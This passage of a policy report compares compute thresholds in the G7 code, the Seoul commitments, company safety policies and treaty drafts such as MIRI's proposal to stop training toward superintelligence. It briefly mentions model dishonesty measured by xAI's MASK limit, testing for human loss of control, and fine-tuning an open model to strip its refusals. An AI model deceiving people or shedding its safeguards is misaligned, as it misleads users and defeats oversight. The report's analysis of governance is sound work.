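| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary, October 2023 | Whether it develops "the most advanced AI systems" | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Political statement by governments, November 2023 | Nothing; it puts no duties on developers | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary, May 2024 | Whether it has signed, and whether its model matches the most advanced ones | None |
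| OECD reporting framework | Voluntary, February 2025; second version May 2026 | Whether it chooses to report | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force | How each country applies the treaty to private companies | None |

### Advanced compared with what?

The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code offers guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. It shortens this term to "advanced AI systems" in its list of eleven actions, which include testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about incidents.

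Like South Korea's technology condition, the code doesn't specify how advanced a system must be, so each developer has to judge for itself. Some actions require a second judgement. Under one action, developers should publish transparency reports for all "new significant releases", so a company that makes a modest update to a fairly good model must decide whether the model is advanced and whether the update is significant.

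A summit in Britain produced the Bletchley Declaration two days later. It described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. It also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities, which brings in small but dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. Leaders of ten countries and the EU built on the declaration in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

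The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a much broader convention, which covers the use of AI systems in general. Each party has some choice over how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these choices. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, which includes a compute threshold, although the treaty itself does not.

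Canada, Japan, the UK and the United States have also signed, and the private-sector clause does not seem to require them to adopt a threshold. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified the convention by late October. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four had come in December 2026, the treaty would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

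### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments describe what a developer should do in more detail than the other texts. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), apply to general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". As in South Korea, a model can fall outside the definition once a more capable one appears. A company could also sign without having a frontier model to assess.

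For a model that does qualify, the company promises to:

1. assess its risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it, with advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and explain how it chose them;
3. monitor how close the model is to those thresholds, and describe the safeguards that will keep it below them;
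4. stop developing the model, or not release it, if no safeguards can do that.

These thresholds have little in common with a compute threshold except the name.

| | Compute threshold in New York's law | Company threshold under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | Capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors |
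| Who sets it | The legislature | The company |
| When the developer can tell | Before training, from its plans | Mostly after testing the model |
| What follows | Published documents and incident reports | Safeguards or, if they fail, no further development or release |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Fines, for large developers | None in the text |

The commitments do not list compute among the possible measures, though "other relevant risk factors" could include it. The promised consequence of crossing a threshold is much more drastic than anything that follows from passing 10^26 operations in New York, but each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold.

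A company can also rewrite its own safety rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified them. The new version may be stricter, but no law required OpenAI to keep the old one.

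Companies also set different thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, asks whether its model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Elon Musk's xAI uses percentages. Before release, a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which seems a generous limit.

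Governments knew that thresholds might differ, and at the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared ones for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's announcement. The differences in METR's comparison suggest that companies still lacked a common standard a year and a half later.

Not every signatory has published a policy. The deadline was the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's list in December 2025 included ten of the original sixteen companies. It omitted IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

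### Growth in compute as a reason to test again

A company that has tested one model needs to know when the next is different enough to need new tests. Some companies have used growth in compute to decide. One advantage over a fixed threshold is that a rule based on growth can apply repeatedly as a model is trained further, whereas a model passes 10^26 operations only once.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its "effective compute" was at least four times that of the last model assessed this way, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose Anthropic had comprehensively assessed a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then trained another with 4 × 10^25 FLOP using methods twice as efficient. The second model would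 have had four times the effective compute of the first and needed a new assessment, even though its training compute was far below California's threshold.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no such multiple in its rules on timing. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

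Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows that exact figures can be awkward to apply (Anthropic, 2026). The company completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one area, the policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company didn't design its tests to establish that margin because its techniques couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence.

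Anthropic's current policy still mentions effective compute, as an illustration of what the company means by AI doubling the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold. At double the pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter for the risk that people lose control of them, and sooner if performance increases sixfold. That multiple was still in its policy in December 2025. The company notes that the amount of computing can indicate capability, because bigger systems usually perform better.

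Under such a policy, the time limit would probably apply before the compute multiple in most cases. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of ninefold growth a year, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold and almost ten months to grow sixfold, so Anthropic's old six-month limit and Naver's quarterly schedule would both come first. The multiples would matter mainly when a company jumped straight to a much larger model.

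Other companies rely on tests and dates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company checks for a material gain in capability. It considers the model's size, origin, benchmark scores and the kinds of data it handles, but the framework sets no figure for how much growth is enough. Microsoft checks the models its policy covers at least every six months.

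OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers models that count as frontier models in California or as posing systemic risk in the EU, so it follows both jurisdictions' compute thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, doesn't depend on those thresholds. OpenAI therefore included compute thresholds in its policy because of binding law, and the Seoul commitments did not require them.

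### Why negotiated texts avoid numbers

The texts themselves give some reasons for their general wording. The Hiroshima code is a "living document" that the G7 will update to keep up with "rapidly evolving technology". It also allows jurisdictions to take their own approaches, and calls on companies to act while governments work out more lasting and detailed rules. The Seoul companies cited the evolving state of the science when they reserved the right to change their methods.

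A high compute threshold would also have worked against a specific aim of the reporting framework. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the framework for the G7, wants many kinds of organisation to take part. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that broad reporting would help "firms of all sizes" to adopt AI, IT-Online reported.

None of these statements mentions compute, and only the OECD's gives a reason against setting any size limit. Fast-changing technology is a reason to make a threshold easy to amend, as the EU did, but it doesn't rule out setting one. The remaining explanations are inferences from the dates and the membership.

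Disagreement over the figure is a likely reason the G7 code uses the phrase "most advanced", which all parties could accept, instead of a compute threshold. President Biden signed the US executive order, with its threshold of 10^26, on the day the G7 published its code, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 less than six weeks later. A shared number would have required the US or the EU to change its figure by a factor of ten, and Japan, Canada and the UK to accept a kind of rule that none of them had.

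A compute threshold could also have left the Seoul commitments covering few or no models. In September 2025, sixteen months after the summit, South Korea's science ministry still believed that no model anywhere had reached 10^26 FLOP. If that was right, commitments limited to models above that threshold would have covered none when the companies signed them. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered some models, but probably not models from every signatory.

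Precision also matters less for the G7 because it has no inspectors and cannot fine a company that misjudges whether the definition covers it. New York's law has to make clear which companies the state may fine, and inspectors enforcing one of the proposed treaty limits on training would need a quantity to measure.

The subject of the Council of Europe's treaty may be enough to explain why it has no compute threshold. The treaty aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Small systems can cause many of the violations it is meant to prevent, as with the harms that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights described, and a compute threshold would exclude those systems.

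### Who should have reported?

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's eleven actions into a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports. The second version, launched on 28 May 2026, has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI, and is simpler for small firms. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

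By the end of November, the OECD's public list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, including one American company whose name is missing from the list. The company is apparently Google, which Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) named among the first to report. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged in May had published a report in 2026.

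The organizations on the list vary widely. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea that has reported twice. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI are absent, although Mistral AI was among those that pledged.

Nobody can calculate a participation rate from these figures, because the code doesn't identify the organisations that should report. The Seoul signatories are a rough substitute for such a list. Six of the original sixteen have reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the other ten may not develop "the most advanced AI systems", and any that do haven't broken a rule by not reporting, because reporting is voluntary. The OECD doesn't verify the reports, and warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

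Open membership is useful because a hospital choosing software may learn more from a small health company's report than from a frontier laboratory's. A compute threshold would probably have kept the small company out. But the framework also serves to monitor a code written for the most advanced developers, and a growing list of reports can look like progress even if those developers are missing.

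The OECD could keep the framework open to everyone and still ask each model developer whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. That would distinguish the reporting developers that have passed the threshold from those that haven't, but it wouldn't identify developers that don't report. Comparing the OECD's list with New York's planned public list of registered large frontier developers may help identify them.

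## Treaty proposals: setting compute limits that states could enforce

No treaty limiting training compute is in force. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several, but no government appears to have adopted one as its position. Most of the drafts would ban training above a set number of operations, and the proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In New York, a developer that passes the state's threshold of 10^26 FLOP can continue training but has to publish documents and report incidents.

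The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains an example treaty and a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt progress towards AI far more intelligent than people until somebody can build such a system safely, which the authors think could take decades.

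### What the draft bans and what it monitors

The MIRI draft sets three limits on training:

- **10^24 FLOP.** Nobody may train a new model with more than this.
- **10^23 FLOP.** Nobody may use more than this in a run of "post-training", which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- **10^22 FLOP.** Nobody may exceed this without approval.

The third limit is called a monitoring threshold, but it works more like a licence. Before a training run starts, the state must report it to the treaty's technical body and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

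These limits would cover fairly ordinary work. A phone chatbot trained with 9 × 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both inspectors. A model with 70 billion parameters could be trained on 2 trillion tokens with approval, but training it on 3 trillion would be illegal.

Companies could keep running the models they already have. The separate limit on post-training is there because many of those models are free to download and nobody can recall them, though a treaty can still forbid large changes to them. It leaves room for small changes. Take Llama 3.1 405B:

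10^22 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^9

So anyone could train the model on about 4 billion more tokens without asking permission, which is probably more than enough to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

The draft also contains a presumption, much harsher than the EU's. If somebody develops AI above the limits without authorisation, the other parties must assume that the aim is superintelligence. The definition includes no way to rebut this. However, the technical body may allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

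### Why the ban would cover models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. They describe their limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025. That is fair for DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but not for the largest models, since Llama 3.1 405B had used about 40 times the limit a year earlier.

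They limit compute for the usual reason, that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit low because they don't know how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. They also set it low because algorithms will keep improving while governments negotiate, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model when the treaty takes effect than it did in 2025.

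An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), recommended the same global cap of 10^24 FLOP and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. MIRI's proposal cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years of progress made the same cap about nine times looser.

Arms control has precedents for limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made several powers scrap warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads. These cases show that states will sometimes give up weapons they have built, but they aren't evidence that 10^24 is the right figure. The authors call their numbers guesses that need more study. Someone who thought the world could recover from a mistake would reasonably choose a higher limit.

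The proposal sets the lower limit at 10^22 because models of that size have seemed harmless so far and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. The technical body could also use models between the two limits to tell whether algorithms were still improving, since better algorithms would make those models more capable without more compute.

### How much hardware anyone may keep

A limit on operations is hard to enforce if anyone can own enough hardware to break it in secret. The MIRI draft therefore requires clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be in facilities that the state has declared. People can keep up to that amount, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Each state has 120 days to find the larger clusters, move them where necessary and register them, and must then update the register at least every 90 days. Big data centres could stay where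 they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the 16-chip limit might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely.

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at full use, so the limits take this long to reach:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

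At a more typical 40% of peak speed, the times are 18 days and five years. Scher and colleagues also get about a week and two years, but they assume chips running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit one. Developers can't lower their count by using the 8-bit format, because the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

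The hardware limit also limits the effect of a possible loophole. The bans apply to a "training run", and the definitions don't expressly require adding up the compute from several runs on the same model. A developer might therefore claim that a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each needed no approval. Those runs would still take nearly two years on 16 unmonitored chips, and inspectors would see them on a larger cluster.

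A cluster also needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten of Nvidia's later H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed this limit, although they calculate no faster than ten H100s. The rule is meant to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small clusters.

### How the other proposals differ

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the thresholds in four proposals. Besides MIRI's, these are:

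- *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti founded ControlAI, the group that wrote Britain's Sobel bill.
- *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe a "pause button" for large training runs.

| Proposal | Ban on training | Lighter controls | Limits on hardware or speed |
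|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval above 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Reports above 10^25 FLOP | Models may not run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s; reports above 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above a threshold still to be set | None specified | None specified |

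The last two rows differ from Koopmanschap and Barten's version. Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's lower figures as licensing thresholds, but Aguirre asks only for reports at that level and would base licences on capability. They also list a ban at 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper mentions that figure as one that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny and doesn't clearly adopt it as a ban. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Al Ramiah paper, so the group may have intended a ban at 10^25.

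Aguirre's speed limit applies to finished models in use, not to training hardware. But a data centre that can run a model at 10^20 operations per second could also train one, and at full use it would reach the proposed ban in under four months:

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

If Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to the machines used for training, a cluster at that limit would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP. Other states would have a long time to notice the violation. The same cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a hardware limit has to be set to suit the training ban it supports.

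### Who may change the numbers

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would propose new thresholds and an Executive Council would decide whether to adopt them. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

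The veto favours any member that wants looser rules. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year, so that member only has to block each reduction. The emergency power counters this for only a month. A rule that lowered the limit automatically unless the council agreed to keep it would instead favour members that want stricter rules, though states might be less willing to sign a treaty that included it.

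Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit regularly. They suggest that the experts give models a broad set of tests and adjust the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to reveal every danger, but think the tests could show how much algorithms had improved. Aguirre leaves the figures "adjustable as appropriate" by the countries that host AI systems, which is flexible but could result in different limits in different countries.

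### Finding chips and checking their use

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking how known chips are used, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two feasible today. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If inspectors couldn't tell what a known data centre was doing, they could have it switched off.

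Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They would monitor the sites with cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to confirm that it produces the same result. Where these checks weren't good enough, the chips would have to stay off.

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods of control in April 2026. The ratings for the methods most relevant to a treaty are:

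| Method | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirms that declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveals that a large cluster is running | Usable now, but can't reliably identify AI training by itself |
| Chip register | Records each chip's owner and transfers | Near-term |
| Timed signals | Estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers | Near-term as software |
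| Counter on the chip | Measures the operations performed | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Lets an inspector replay parts of a run from saved copies of the model | Needs research and development |
| Remote off-switch | Disables a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Joint digital approval | Blocks a run until several governments sign | Speculative |

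Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. One estimate in the review gives 18 months to four years for developing on-chip controls, and another four years before enough chips have them. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a simpler system within a year, in which a software update gives each chip a budget of operations and stops it when the budget runs out. They rate its resistance to tampering as low. A developer could also split a large run among many chips, each within its budget, unless the system could add up the work across chips.

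MIRI's plan is less exposed to these delays because it starts with human inspectors. Its weak point is the third task, since inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from their cooling equipment. This figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

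Comparing these sizes with the training limits shows how much harder the lower ban would be to enforce:

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full use | Time to 10^27 FLOP at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Under 3 hours | 116 days |

To enforce a ban at 10^27, inspectors need to find only very large sites, which are hard to hide, but at 10^24 they also need to find clusters that don't stand out from above. MIRI's proposal acknowledges that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. It would supplement satellites with sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

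Those methods would find many sites, but probably not all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Further work could probably identify most of the remaining owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Even then, knowing who owns the chips doesn't show which building they are in.

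Somebody could also spread training across many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and, if they worked together perfectly, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so it forbids this, but each site would look legal by itself. Ordinary internet connections used to make such training impractical. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds, though it is unclear whether the technique can scale to the largest models.

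### What happens as algorithms improve

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for any fixed limit, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. At the threefold yearly saving that MIRI cites, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in just over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Aguirre concedes that if the most capable systems improve as quickly as image recognition did, a compute limit won't be useful "for very long".

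Lowering the limit would make the treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters. After enough progress, they would have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI paper describes as doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to stop anyone from funding, publishing or teaching any research the technical body prohibited. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

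*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. It calculated how many past improvements researchers could have developed under various caps, based on the compute they had used. However, researchers are using more compute each year. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs a significant amount will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028, so caps at those levels might begin to slow progress. These caps would limit all the compute a researcher uses in a given period, while MIRI's bans limit each run, so a laboratory subject only to MIRI's bans could still run thousands of small experiments.

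This evidence supports the paper's claim that a compute ban needs a research ban to last. A government that finds a research ban unacceptable could equally conclude from it that a compute limit is a way to gain a few years.

MIRI's plan has also become somewhat less adequate since it was written. MIRI focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. It warned that if models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which would require far more intrusive checks. Companies now use AI to build their next models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has told the prime minister.

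### Would enough countries join?

MIRI says the political will for its treaty does not exist. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs both countries to join, and then nearly all others.

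The main incentive for other countries to join would be access to chips. Members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while exporters would by default have to refuse sales to non-members. Members could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, act to disrupt a dangerous project. This would put great pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on China, which is building its own supply chain. The treaty would also have to succeed everywhere, because in the authors' view even one failure with superintelligence could be fatal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally thought to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them.

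Aguirre suggests an easier first step. In an example in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, the US government asks companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop planning training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It then urges other countries to do the same, and may lift the pause if they refuse. This limits what the United States risks by going first. It is doubtful that other countries would join, because a rival could wait for the pause to end. The plan also needs a willing president, and President Trump opposes attempts to rein in AI.

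### The cost to research and the power of the treaty body

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that research bans are usually a bad idea, but argue that the one they propose could be narrow, partly because few people work at the frontier. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. States could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The American government has long treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

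The paper expresses hope that the harm outside AI will be negligible, which seems optimistic. Climate scientists and drug companies also use AI chips, and a ban on designing more efficient ones would raise their costs. It is also hard to separate a better method for reading medical scans from a better method for training general models, because the same technique often serves both.

The treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments enormous power. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a modest language model would have to show its code and data to an international body, then wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Ansari raises a related concern that remote off-switches could give chip-producing countries power over everyone else's computers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone used a switch would spread that power, but nobody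 has designed such a system in detail.

MIRI replies that the alternative is worse because a company that builds an obedient superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. Its proposed safeguards for the treaty are narrow legal powers, transparency, shared control, and more limited inspector access to military and intelligence sites. The comparison is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. For those who don't, the treaty would certainly concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that is only speculative, and the safeguards would do little for countries without a seat on the council.

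### Licensing large training runs instead

Belfield proposes a system that would let frontier training continue under supervision. It combines four institutions:

1. **National regulators.** Developers would give notice of training runs above a compute threshold, which would rise over time. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually regulators could refuse a run whose risks were not low enough.
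2. **An international AI agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would check that countries met common safeguards while also promoting research and sharing the benefits.
3. **An agreement on chips.** Countries that didn't meet the agency's standards couldn't import the most advanced chips.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites.

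Belfield's proposal would require developers to get permission for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the decision would depend on the risk. Most developers, including the Brazilian university, would fall below that threshold. Countries that joined would gain access to chips and research, and the system could grow out of existing national rules. But China might see an American-led project as an attempt to win the race, whereas MIRI's draft gives China an equal veto.

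Belfield's plan also depends on large, visible clusters. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made those clusters unnecessary. A threshold that rises over time could make this problem worse, because it would exempt larger runs while smaller ones became more capable.

The main disagreement is over whether a regulator could tell if a frontier training run is safe. Belfield compares approval to the safety cases that operators must make for nuclear power plants. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make a very advanced AI share human values, so an inspector would have no sound basis for approving such a run. If they are right, Belfield's licensing system would in practice ban the largest runs, because regulators would have to refuse them.

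Governments could take the first steps before settling that question. Belfield's chip agreement begins with a register of the most advanced chips, followed by random audits. MIRI researchers also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures that increase trust between countries.
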